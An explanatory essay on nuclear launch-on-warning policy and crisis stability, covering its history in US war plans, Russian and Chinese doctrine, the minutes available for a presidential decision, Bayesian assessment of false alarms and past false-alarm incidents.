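# Crisis stability and launch on warning: how short decision times affect the value of waiting out a nuclear alert

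## Launch on warning and crisis stability

Launch on warning is a nuclear strategy in which a country fires its missiles in retaliation after its sensors report an attack but before any attacking warhead detonates. US war plans have included this option since 1979, Russia's published doctrine provides for it, and China has been building the satellites, radars and command arrangements it requires. The strategy exists because some nuclear missiles are in fixed silos whose locations an opponent knows. An accurate attack would destroy many of them, so a country that wants to be sure of using them has to fire them before the warheads arrive.

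The report of an attack may be a false alarm, however. Early-warning systems (the satellites, radars and command centres that detect and assess missile launches) have produced false alarms in both the United States and Russia. A leader who receives such a report has minutes to decide. A leader who waits may still be able to retaliate with whatever survives, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. In a study from around 1960, the planning board of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, pointed out that commanders could recall bombers but not missiles, and doubted that US doctrine would permit a missile launch on a warning system's data alone. The National Security Archive (2019) includes the study in its collection of declassified papers on the subject.

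A leader in this position has two actions to choose from, and the attack is either real or not, which gives four outcomes.

| | The attack is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch at once** | The silo missiles escape and retaliation is heavier, but the attack still lands | The country starts a nuclear war by mistake, and its opponent retaliates |
| **Wait** | The attack destroys many silo missiles, and the country retaliates with what survives | Nothing happens, and the error comes to light |

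Launching on warning saves missiles, and with them the ability to hit targets that the surviving forces might not reach, but it does not stop warheads already in flight. A leader has to weigh what the country would lose by absorbing a real attack instead of launching at once against the damage of a war begun on a false alarm. The launch threshold is the probability of a real attack above which launching has a lower expected loss (the sum of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability) than waiting. A later radar track may confirm the first report or fail to, and the value of waiting is the expected loss that a leader avoids by gathering more evidence before an irreversible choice.

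### The weapons and the words

The deadline comes mostly from silo-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are ready to fire within minutes and cannot move. Submarines on patrol are hard to find, so their missiles can wait. Bombers are vulnerable on the ground, but they can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. For these reasons, as the Congressional Research Service has noted, a president could choose to delay the American response.

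A country has a second-strike capability if its submarines or other hidden forces could still inflict unacceptable damage after it had absorbed an attack. Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, argued that Russia and the United States both have this capability and could therefore both renounce launch on warning without weakening deterrence. His background as a retired Russian major general gives the argument some weight. However, it does not cover planners who want more than guaranteed retaliation, and who want the silo missiles in particular to strike the opponent's remaining forces.

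A counterforce strike is an attack on the opponent's nuclear forces and their command. Riding out an attack, or ride-out, means absorbing it and deciding on retaliation afterwards. Preemption means striking first in the belief that the other side is about to strike, whereas launch on warning means launching after warning systems detect an attack.

"Launch under attack" is harder to define, because Americans and Russians have used it for different things. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as a launch after warning of a nuclear attack and before the first impact, which makes it the same as launch on warning. Soviet planners meant a strike that begins after the first warheads have exploded on Soviet territory, while others are still on their way. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, dates the start of the Soviet move towards this posture to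 the early 1980s. The two usages differ by a matter of minutes, but a false alarm can cause a launch under the American definition, whereas a faulty satellite reading would not have been enough under the Soviet procedure, since no warhead would have exploded.

Even American usage was inconsistent. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and critic of the policy, reported that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command also used "launch under attack" to mean a delayed launch by commanders who had been given launch authority in advance but had to wait for confirmation of an attack.

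### Crisis stability

Crisis stability exists when neither side in a crisis gains by striking first out of fear that the other will. The political scientist Hermann, in the late-1980s essay *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, defined it as mutual confidence that both sides still face very strong disincentives to a major attack, even under grave and sudden threats. He thought it too narrow to consider only whether enough of each side's weapons would survive any attack to leave neither with a reason to hurry. Under his definition, crisis stability depends partly on what leaders believe, which can change within days while the arsenals stay the same.

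Hermann described how a crisis might weaken that confidence. Leaders may discover that their forces or plans are weaker than they thought, perhaps because key units are away for maintenance. They order precautions, such as dispersing bombers, and the opponent interprets these as preparations to attack and responds with its own. Fatigue, stress and deliberate deception make all of this harder to judge. Leaders may come to believe both that their retaliatory force would not survive and that war is coming anyway. They may then see a first-strike advantage, meaning a better outcome from striking first than from being struck first, and each side must consider that the other may see it too. The economist Thomas Schelling modeled this reciprocal fear mathematically.

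Launch on warning can both strengthen and weaken crisis stability. Its defenders argue that it removes the first-strike advantage, because an attacker who must expect to hit empty silos, with their missiles already launched, gains little by attacking. Harold Brown, then president of Caltech and a US delegate to the arms talks with Moscow, argued in 1970 that a capability to launch on unambiguous warning would make a Soviet strike on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition.

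K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, read Brown's paper and was not persuaded. He feared that a launch-on-warning posture could push one side or the other to act hastily in a crisis. A country that plans to launch within minutes raises its readiness when tension rises, and its opponent can see this but can't be sure why. The opponent also knows that a fault in the first country's sensors could now trigger a real attack, so it shortens its own reaction time. If both countries follow the policy, one false alarm is enough to start a nuclear exchange, because the mistaken launch gives the other country a correct warning.

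Launch on warning makes a calculated first strike less attractive and a mistaken war more likely. Which effect is larger depends on how tempting a first strike would be without the policy, and on how often and in what circumstances the sensors go wrong. Brown and Smith disagreed more about these factors than about the logic. Brown conceded that launch on warning was not a "sure tactic" and stopped short of recommending it as doctrine.

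### How the option entered American war plans

The idea of launching on warning is almost as old as the ICBM. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, told President Eisenhower that infrared detection of a missile launch could give the United States time to fire its own missiles before the attack destroyed them. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, rejected the idea. According to one witness, he angrily told an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy held office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles (the standard American silo ICBM) so that enough would survive.

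In 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command were worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from taking off. They concluded that the best military response was to "fire on warning". They judged this politically unacceptable for the time being, but hoped that new sensors and faster presidential procedures would weaken the objections. Such sensors came into service in the early 1970s, on satellites that could detect the exhaust of a rising missile. Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974, at least five years before the option appeared in the war plan.

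Officials argued about launch on warning in private throughout the decade, and some of its sharpest critics were hawks. Paul Nitze, who had long warned of Soviet strength, said in 1970 that it would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. But he admitted that the United States might "be forced" into it if its silos became vulnerable. The alternatives he saw were to build a first-strike capability or to give up land-based missiles and rely on those at sea. Gerard Smith, who led the US delegation to the arms talks, asked his Soviet counterparts whether governments should fire missiles on a "possibly fallible reading" of warning signals. He accepted that Soviet uncertainty about American intentions might deter an attack, but thought the danger of Moscow misunderstanding US policy was greater.

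Carl Builder and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that worked closely with the Air Force, took a more awkward position in 1975. They wanted the United States to have the technical ability to launch under attack, so that no opponent could count on catching the missiles in their silos. But they advised against announcing it as policy, and they did not think the survival of the ICBMs was important enough to justify such a commitment if the moment came. In effect, they hoped the opponent would take the option more seriously than they did. Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials took a similar line that year, preferring to leave Moscow uncertain about whether the United States would launch.

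In 1978, Carter administration analysts granted that the option to launch on warning might strengthen deterrence by making a Soviet first strike more uncertain, but they did not consider it a workable way to keep the ICBM force effective. A president could decide within minutes, they wrote, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." Another paper from the period called launch on warning "dangerous, wrong, and ineffective," but censors have blacked out most of its argument.

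Brown, by then Carter's defence secretary, nevertheless accepted launch under attack as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence, explicitly not as a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable. On 1 October 1979 it became part of SIOP-5D, then the current version of the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war. William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House security staff, wrote a memorandum asking for its removal. He argued that warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the missiles would be aimed at empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets. If the president then ordered a larger attack, explosions from the first attack would destroy many of the American warheads in the second. The memo probably never got past his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Supporters of the deterrence argument never really answered Odom's point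 about targets, which would hold even if the warning were perfect.

Presidential policy stayed more cautious than the war plan. In 1980 Carter's Presidential Directive 59 treated launch on warning as a capability the United States should have, but not as its policy. Under Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13, of October 1981, the United States would not rely on launching its forces irrevocably on warning, but had to be ready to launch its recallable bombers. The directive also aimed to leave Soviet planners highly uncertain about what the United States would do. During the 1980s planners nonetheless expanded the launch-under-attack option, which had covered only Minuteman missiles, to include bombers and submarine missiles. George W. Bush criticised the high alert level as a candidate and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture.

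### Declared policy and actual procedure in late 2026

Current American policy still distinguishes between having the option to launch under attack and relying on it. In the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the last formal review of its kind, the Biden administration stated that the United States can launch during an attack but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy", and that its forces are "postured to withstand an initial attack". President Biden then issued classified guidance, reportedly in April 2024 (Mount and Kristensen, *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, 2024). The public version, the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), repeats this position and includes an instruction for the military to keep reducing any pressure to launch while under attack.

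The ICBMs nonetheless remain on day-to-day alert. The 2022 review defends this on grounds of crisis stability, arguing that lowering their readiness could tempt an adversary to attack, or to raise its own readiness as a means of coercion. The argument is serious, but keeping the missiles on alert also keeps in place the machinery for a launch within minutes, whatever the stated policy. The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to some analysts, prompt launch under attack took priority over every other option during the Cold War, and the United States built its command system to make it possible. If they are right, a president who wanted to follow the stated policy that the United States "does not rely on" launch under attack would have to work against the procedures.

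The Trump administration has been reworking this guidance. It chose a "nuclear strategy review" over a formal posture review, and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official in charge, described the review's direction at a conference in August 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the planned revisions give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes. They may give less to "damage limitation", the requirement that US forces be able to destroy or disable an opponent's nuclear weapons. The reported plans do not change the option to launch under attack. The review was still in progress on 2 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026).

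A smaller damage-limitation role could indirectly weaken the military case for launching ICBMs quickly, because much of that case was that the missiles had to reach urgent targets, such as enemy missile bases, in time. It might also ease the pressure on the other side to launch early. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control, argued in *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) that American plans to destroy opposing forces give Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis, before US weapons can arrive.

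Russia's published doctrine has moved towards launch on warning. The 2020 text reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receipt of "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. The 2024 revision added reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which includes aircraft. Podvig accepts that these clauses allow a launch on sensor data alone, but doubts that Russian commanders would act this way. The Soviet procedure waited for detonations because Moscow's location left very little warning time, and that has not changed. The declarations may be meant only to worry an attacker. Blair argued instead that launch on warning became central to the Soviet and then the Russian posture as sensors improved, and the National Security Archive reads President Putin's remarks in October 2018 as strong support for this view. Podvig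 has the better evidence about the Soviet system, but both sides are inferring what present-day Russia would do. When planning against a false alarm, it is prudent to assume that the option is real.

China's preparations have diverged from its declared policy in a different way. For decades it kept a small arsenal of around two hundred warheads, stored them apart from the missiles and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Early warning hardly mattered because China would respond only after a strike. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, traces the change through the Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military. The 2019 report treated launch on warning as an aspiration. Four years later, the Pentagon described China as putting into practice what Chinese texts call an "early warning counterstrike", and its December 2025 report again described China as moving towards the posture. David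 Logan and Phillip Saunders, in a July 2025 study for a Pentagon agency, concluded that China now has what launch on warning needs: the sensors, the command chain and forces ready within minutes. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, keeps part of its arsenal on continuous alert.

Most of this comes from American assessments, and Beijing has not confirmed any change of doctrine. Chinese sources conflict on launch on warning. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a work by a Chinese military academy, allows a rapid counterstrike once it is certain that the enemy has launched but before the warheads detonate, and treats this as compatible with no first use. In 2019 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that launch on warning violates the principle of no first use and called on all nuclear powers to abandon the practice.

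China's hardware for an "early warning counterstrike" is also limited. Logan and Saunders count at least seven large radars, but estimates of the number of warning satellites range from three to five. With so few satellites, losing one could blind the space-based part of the system. In a crisis, Beijing might then mistake a fault in a single satellite for the start of an attack.

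## Where the minutes go between detection and impact

A missile from a silo in Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The president's decision window is only part of that time. Officers first have to notice the launch, judge whether it is an attack, and find and brief the president. After the president chooses, they have to send the order, and crews have to fire their missiles early enough to get them away before the warheads land.

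Nearly all the published figures describe the American procedure, and two works set it out minute by minute. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) follows a large Russian attack from the first launch to the first explosions. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's thesis written after a run of false alarms between 1978 and 1980, gives a timeline of the same kind. The decision windows in the two works differ by at least seven minutes.

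### Noticing the launch

An ICBM burns its engines for four to seven minutes after launch, and American satellites can see the heat of the exhaust. In Blair's timeline, a satellite detects the missile one minute after launch. Marsh allowed half a minute for a first report that something had happened, and another minute and a half for a message with the launch point and direction. Ground stations pass the data to several command centres at once, including NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

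The operators who read warning signals have less than two minutes to evaluate and report them, according to Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*. By minute four in Blair's timeline, the warning teams must state whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America.

After the engines burn out, the satellites can detect little. The next evidence comes from radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, which cannot detect a missile until it rises above their horizon. Knight-Boyle (2025) estimates in *All the King's Weapons* that this happens about ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch site. Blair allows ten to fifteen minutes, and Marsh allowed five and a half to nine and a half.

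The radars matter because American officers follow a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical principles to agree before officers assess a warning as a viable threat. In the early 1960s radar was the United States' only source of missile warning, and planners expected it to give them about fifteen minutes, according to papers in the National Security Archive collection. Satellites roughly doubled the warning time, but a president who insists on radar confirmation loses much of the added time.

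### The conferences

Officers confer while the sensors work, in what Marsh described as three stages. When a screen showed a possible launch, the duty officer at any of four command posts could call a missile display conference. NORAD's commander then checked with the operators at the sensor sites, and if their own displays were empty, he ended the conference and looked for a fault. If the sites confirmed the launch, he called a threat assessment conference. This brought in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior people, who could begin protecting the forces, for instance by preparing bombers for take-off. The last stage was the missile attack conference, which included the president and had never been called when Marsh wrote.

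These conferences screen out nearly every warning before it reaches the president. Between 1977 and 1983, officers held 999 display conferences to evaluate possible threats, but only six threat assessment conferences. In a real attack, however, Marsh estimated that each stage would take about a minute if all went smoothly, and that some of this time would overlap the wait for radar.

Present practice is similar but more flexible. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that the formal process normally brings in increasingly senior people and adds the president only if necessary. In a sudden massive attack, the head of Strategic Command or the officer running the Pentagon centre would probably bring in the president immediately. The Pentagon centre calls the White House Military Office, which connects the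 president to a secure line. Blair thought the first contact might be a call to the president's mobile phone.

In Blair's timeline, reaching the president takes until minute nine. About a dozen senior advisers and commanders should also join the call, but some have failed to join in time, in exercises and in real events. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The head of Strategic Command then has about one minute to describe the threat, explain the options and their consequences (mainly the number of civilian deaths in Russia) and make a recommendation.

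### The choice and the launch

The president chooses from a "black book" of prepared strike options, which planners simplified after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for fast decisions. One former White House military aide compared the simplified version to the breakfast menu at a Denny's diner. Strategic Command can also write a new plan during a crisis, but lawyers have to review it, and only a strike with a few weapons could be ready quickly. With minutes left, the practical choice is between a prepared option and waiting.

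If the president orders a launch, the Pentagon centre confirms the president's identity by asking for a code from a card the president carries. The centre then writes and transmits an order about half the length of a tweet, containing the chosen option, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. The missile crews check the order against codes they hold, set the targets and send the launch signal. According to the National Park Service, two officers did this during the Cold War by taking keys from a locked red safe, strapping themselves into their chairs, reading the code aloud to each other and turning the keys together. The missiles then leave their silos over about five minutes.

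The last useful launch time is the latest moment a missile can leave its silo and still escape an arriving warhead. The president's deadline is earlier, because the crews need time to receive the order and carry it out. The table gives times in minutes after the enemy's launch, except where it gives a duration.

| | Blair | Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite reports the launch | minute 1 | minute 0.5 to 2 |
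| First assessment of the threat | minute 4 | minute 2.5 |
| Radar confirms it | minute 10 to 15 | minute 5.5 to 9.5 |
| President has the assessment | minute 10 | minute 6 to 10 |
| Time needed after the choice | 10 minutes | 3 to 6 minutes |
| First warheads land | minute 27 to 30 | minute 30 |
| Decision window | 7 minutes | 14 to 21 minutes |

### The subtraction

By Blair's figures, the steps before the president's choice take ten minutes of a 30-minute missile flight: one for detection, three for assessment, five for reaching the president and one for the briefing. The steps after the choice take another ten: about one for authentication, two for writing and sending the order, two for the crews' work and five for launching the whole force.

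30 − (1 + 3 + 5 + 1) − (1 + 2 + 2 + 5) = 10

The president therefore has ten minutes if the first warheads land at minute 30. Blair puts the first landings at minute 27, which leaves only seven minutes.

Most of these steps follow one another, so a minute saved in any of them adds a minute to the window. The president gains the same minute whether warning crews reach a judgement in three minutes instead of four or missiles launch in four minutes instead of five. But some steps overlap. Radars look for the missiles while officers are trying to reach the president, and a president who wants both kinds of evidence before choosing has to wait for the slower of the two. If the briefing ends at minute 10 and radar confirmation arrives at minute 15, a faster briefing does not help. In Blair's timeline, a president who waits for the radar has two minutes left.

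Faster assessment can mean weaker evidence, whereas faster missiles do not affect the quality of the warning. According to the Nautilus Institute's (2026) summary of Strategic Command's released instruction on missile warning, the doctrine for regional warnings accepts some risk of false warnings to gain more time to alert people.

A president who misses the deadline for ordering a launch by one minute would lose only part of the silo force. If the missiles leave at an even rate over five minutes and the warheads all arrive together, about a fifth of the missiles would still be in their silos when the warheads hit.

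### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of the president's decision time vary widely. The shortest is in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline by the arms control researcher Lewis that leaves "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. Blair gave "roughly six minutes" in the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* and at most ten in an interview published by The Japan Times (2017). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) reports less than ten. A 2012 commission of Global Zero, a group that campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, estimated "at most twelve minutes", a figure that Brown, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, repeats. Marsh's estimate of 14 to 21 minutes is well above the others.

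Much of the disagreement is about how long a launch takes after the president decides. Marsh allowed three minutes to send the order and launch, or six if people were shocked or confused, and did not count a five-minute salvo separately. RAND analysts estimated in 1975 that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision. Analysts at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas counted eleven minutes for the crews to receive, check and carry out the order, and four more to decode and transmit messages. The Air Force had lengthened the crews' part from six minutes to eleven so that no crew would try to launch before the others were ready. Blair, who had served on a launch crew, thought the McDonnell Douglas figure was out of date and that launching took three minutes at most.

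If the missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and the briefing ends at minute ten, the president has 13 minutes to decide by RAND's figure and five by McDonnell Douglas's.

The rest of the disagreement comes from the start of the window. Marsh allotted hardly any time to finding, connecting and briefing the president, while Blair allotted six minutes. Some estimates also assume the president will act before radar confirmation, and others do not make clear when the clock starts. Around ten minutes is reasonable for a president who is easy to reach and willing to act on satellite data. For one who waits for the radars, two to seven minutes is more realistic. Twelve minutes is possible only if both the briefing and the launch go unusually fast.

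### A missile from a nearby submarine

A submarine close to the American coast can shorten the flight to about 15 minutes, half the time from Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, the procedure on paper leaves enough time to detect an attack, brief the president and get the missiles away. That is hard to maintain for a submarine attack on the silos. With Blair's figures, the same subtraction gives:

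15 − 10 − 10 = −5

The president would have had to give the order at minute five, when officers had just begun trying to reach the White House. Some steps would go faster in an emergency, but they would have to save five minutes in total before the president had any time to decide.

Marsh assumed a flight of 12 minutes and a faster procedure. If radar confirmed the launch after five and a half minutes and NORAD's commander took half a minute to assess it, the president had three minutes to decide if launching took three minutes, and none if it took six. If the radar took nine and a half minutes, the president had no time to decide under either assumption. She may have been too pessimistic about the radar, since she used the timing for land-based missiles. Elsewhere in the thesis she wrote that radar would detect submarine missiles two to five minutes after launch, which would give the president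 up to three more minutes.

Even so, launch on warning is barely possible against such an attack. The president would have to act on warning from a single type of sensor or have given commanders launch authority beforehand. Submarine missiles were not accurate enough to threaten the silos in the 1970s, but the "pindown" attack that worried Strategic Air Command did not depend on hitting them. If ICBMs followed such an attack, the last useful launch time would depend on the submarine missiles, even with the ICBMs still 15 minutes away.

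### Threats to the president and to communications

An attacker can also shorten the window by striking the command system instead of the missiles. Marsh described submarines firing at Washington, NORAD and the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces, with flight times of four to 15 minutes, to paralyse the American command while a larger attack from Soviet missile fields was in flight. The missiles would survive the opening attack, but there might be nobody left with the authority to launch them, or no working link to the crews. A launch order would then have to go out before the first warhead reached the president or the communications network.

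Under these conditions, the size of an attack is a poor guide to its urgency. A few warheads pose no threat to hundreds of silos, so a president would have little reason to launch in response. But because the president could be a target, even a small strike might endanger the command system, as Carnegie Endowment (2019) points out.

The United States has tried to loosen this constraint with bunkers, a legal line of succession and airborne command posts. One type of aircraft can take over from the Pentagon command centre, and another can launch the ICBMs if their control centres are disabled. How much these measures relieve the pressure depends on whether the president trusts them in the few minutes available. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for the Pentagon that Congress required, called an attack on national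 leadership the most worrisome threat to decision time. They warned that a president who thought the command system fragile, or did not expect to survive, might feel pressure to order strikes before the system failed.

### Other ways to lose minutes

A missile can also fly on a depressed trajectory, which is flatter than the most fuel-efficient path. Because the missile stays lower, radar detects it later. For a submarine-launched missile, this delays confirmation during an already short flight. The warhead also heats up more on re-entry and becomes less accurate, which matters less against a city or an airfield than against a silo. Firing from 500 miles off the coast instead of 1,000 also reduces the time to respond. In Marsh's calculation, the shorter flight and later radar contact together left no time to decide.

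Hypersonic glide vehicles ride up on a rocket and then manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. They are no faster than an ICBM, which already reaches about seven kilometres a second, but they fly lower than a ballistic warhead and can change course. Satellites can still detect the rocket, but radars see the vehicle late and warning crews cannot easily work out where it will land. Chambers and colleagues expected such weapons, along with advanced cruise missiles, to reduce the time for a response, and judged in 2019 that systems able to detect and track them were many years away. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight, leaving no warning before the first explosion.

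### Is the deadline overstated?

Officials and military advisers often object that the timeline makes the decision look more rushed than it would be. Chambers and colleagues, who interviewed 33 current and former officials and other experts, found that the president and advisers would move back and forth between assessing the situation and considering responses, rather than follow a fixed sequence from warning to launch, and could decide at any point not to use nuclear weapons. They concluded that minutes would matter only if an opponent tried to destroy most of the American force and seemed likely to succeed, which they considered extremely unlikely. In most other nuclear crises, they wrote, the president would have hours or days.

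Hustus (2015), in *Keeping ICBMs “On Alert” Enhances Presidential Decision-Making*, argued from his experience as an adviser to the Air Force that the decision has three phases: years of planning, a choice under a deadline, and the time between that choice and its execution. He wrote that taking missiles off alert would lengthen only the last phase and would not give the president more time to choose. He also saw little use in spending the half hour designing a response. He argued that if riding out an attack is the best course, a president does better to consider retaliation after a damage assessment.

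These critics are right that the seven or ten minutes limit only the choice to launch the silo missiles before impact, and that a president can always wait. The pressure of the deadline therefore depends on how many silos would survive and how much the country needs them. Hustus's argument about the phases is weaker. The second phase has a deadline only because the missiles can be launched before impact. Without that option the president would have fewer choices, as Hustus says, but would also have more time, because he or she could keep considering the response after the warheads landed.

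Preparing strike options years in advance does not help much with the hardest part of the decision either, which is judging whether a particular warning is true. A crisis that builds for days does save some minutes. If the president and the main advisers were already on the line when the first assessment came in at minute four, and the briefing still took a minute, Blair's window would grow from seven minutes to twelve, but radar confirmation would still not arrive before minute ten. Fighting might also have damaged some of the warning sensors by then, a problem Chambers and colleagues raised themselves.

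They also found that most of the people likely to advise the president had very little exposure to the procedure. Military staff rehearse it routinely, but since the end of the Cold War senior officials with broad responsibilities have generally not made it a priority. Their first recommendation was to prepare these advisers better, so they would not have to learn the procedure while missiles were in the air.

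## How far an alarm should be believed

In those few minutes a president has to judge whether the reported missiles exist. Even with reliable sensors, that judgment should also depend on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines this likelihood with the reliability of the sensors.

### The arithmetic of an alarm

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that an attack is under way divided by the probability that it is not. It also uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting this alarm if there is an attack divided by the probability of getting it if there is none.

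odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any real system. Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times more likely when an attack is real than when it is not. In peacetime, if the odds of an attack before the alarm are 1 to 1,000,000, the alarm raises them to 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1%. There would be about a thousand false alarms for every real one. In a grave crisis, the odds beforehand might be 1 to 100, and the same alarm would raise them to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

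Suppose a second sensor detects 99% of real attacks and reports an attack 1% of the time when there is none. Suppose too that its errors are independent, so whatever fooled the first sensor is no more likely to fool the second. If the second sensor also reports an attack, the odds of a real one rise another 99-fold. If it shows nothing, they fall 99-fold.

| Evidence | Probability of attack, peacetime | Probability of attack, crisis |
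|---|---|---|
| No alarm yet | 0.0001% | 1% |
| One sensor reports an attack | 0.1% | 91% |
| An independent second sensor agrees | 9% | 99.9% |
| An independent second sensor shows nothing | 0.001% | 9% |
| The second sensor agrees, but half of all false alarms come from a fault that affects both | 0.2% | 95% |

With these numbers, an attack remains improbable in peacetime even if two sensors agree, but in the crisis an alarm from one sensor is almost convincing. Whether 91% would justify firing depends on the launch threshold.

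If a working radar should have detected the missiles by now and has not, that is strong evidence against an alarm. But the radar can't detect missiles until they rise above its horizon, so for roughly the first ten minutes of an ICBM attack an empty screen is not evidence either way. Silence was also informative before Pearl Harbor. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2015) applied a Bayesian model to the weeks before the attack and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which American analysts misinterpreted.

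*What Are the Odds* (2013), an article in the *Nonproliferation Review*, argues that classical statistics work poorly for estimating the probability of nuclear attack because no nuclear war has yet supplied any data. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of the American command system, therefore defines probability as a degree of belief. Under this definition, two competent officers can look at the same display and reasonably disagree about how likely an attack is if one of them already thought war was more likely.

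### Why the rule asks for two kinds of sensor

A warning satellite has to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so it also reacts to other things. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, noted that phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can give off infrared signatures much like a missile's. A second satellite of the same design might give the same false reading over the same patch of ground.

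Radar and infrared satellites make different mistakes. In 1960 a new warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon. An infrared satellite, had there been one, would have shown nothing, because the moon has no exhaust plume. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite, but it gives no radar track. A false alarm from both kinds of sensor at once therefore usually requires two unrelated errors within the same few minutes.

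This reasoning fails if the sensors have a part in common. According to a 2018 reading guide from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the physicist Ashton Carter, later a defence secretary, argued in 1987 that redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports on the same day unless they share a way of failing. In the last row of the table, half of all false alarms come from a common fault, so the second sensor wrongly agrees about 50% of the time instead of 1%, and its agreement only doubles the odds of a real attack.

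In the American system of 1980, such a fault was most likely to occur in the computers. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts. All the other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results. Three command posts that received the same NORAD message therefore had only one piece of evidence between them.

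Infrared sensors and radar can together establish that a missile is in flight, but not that it is part of an attack, because a test launch also has a hot exhaust and a radar track.

### What a crisis does to the evidence

A crisis raises the odds of an attack before any alarm sounds, so a leader needs weaker evidence to believe an alarm. A leader who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 million to become 90% sure of an attack. Starting from odds of 1 to 100, a ratio of 900 is enough.

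This reasoning is sound as long as the leader counts the crisis only once. According to Blair, NORAD in effect gave strategic intelligence, its running estimate of the likelihood of an attack, the same weight as its satellites and radars. If so, a tense month could take the place of one of the two sensors in producing a high-confidence warning. A president who then found that warning more believable because of the crisis would be counting the same tension twice.

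The sensors' evidence may also be weaker in a crisis. An opponent who disperses bombers or fires test missiles creates more signals that resemble an attack, and a smaller share of them are real. If this lowered the likelihood ratio in the illustration from 1,000 to 100, the probability of attack after a crisis alarm would be 50% instead of 91%.

Podvig considers the low odds of a surprise attack one of the main protections the Soviet Union had. Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, so they could dismiss an alarm that came without either. In a real crisis, the same expectation would have made them more inclined to believe an alarm.

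### Simulated attacks on live screens

On 13 January 1978, a senior Communist Party official was visiting an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To demonstrate the system, the unit's commander ran its combat computer in training mode without telling the division or the army above him. The training data depicted a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's in Moscow, before the early-warning army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact. Podvig, who recounts the incident, does not explain how the officers there learned that the alarm was false. In March 1979, the Soviet system made a similar error when it processed an American missile track used for calibration as if it were real. Neither alarm set off the procedure for retaliation.

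False alarms caused by simulated data are hard to recognize because engineers design the data to look like an attack. Officers cannot spot the error from the picture alone, so they have to check it against other information.

American officers had to judge whether an alarm was real on 9 November 1979, when a test scenario got into NORAD's live warning computer and the display showed a mass raid, with more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, sent Brzezinski the explanation that Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Brown conceded that NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was spurious. But the satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites showed no launches and the radars no submarine missiles. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed the contradiction within 60 seconds. The Pentagon's duty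 officer had called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false in less than six minutes, still nearly half the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine.

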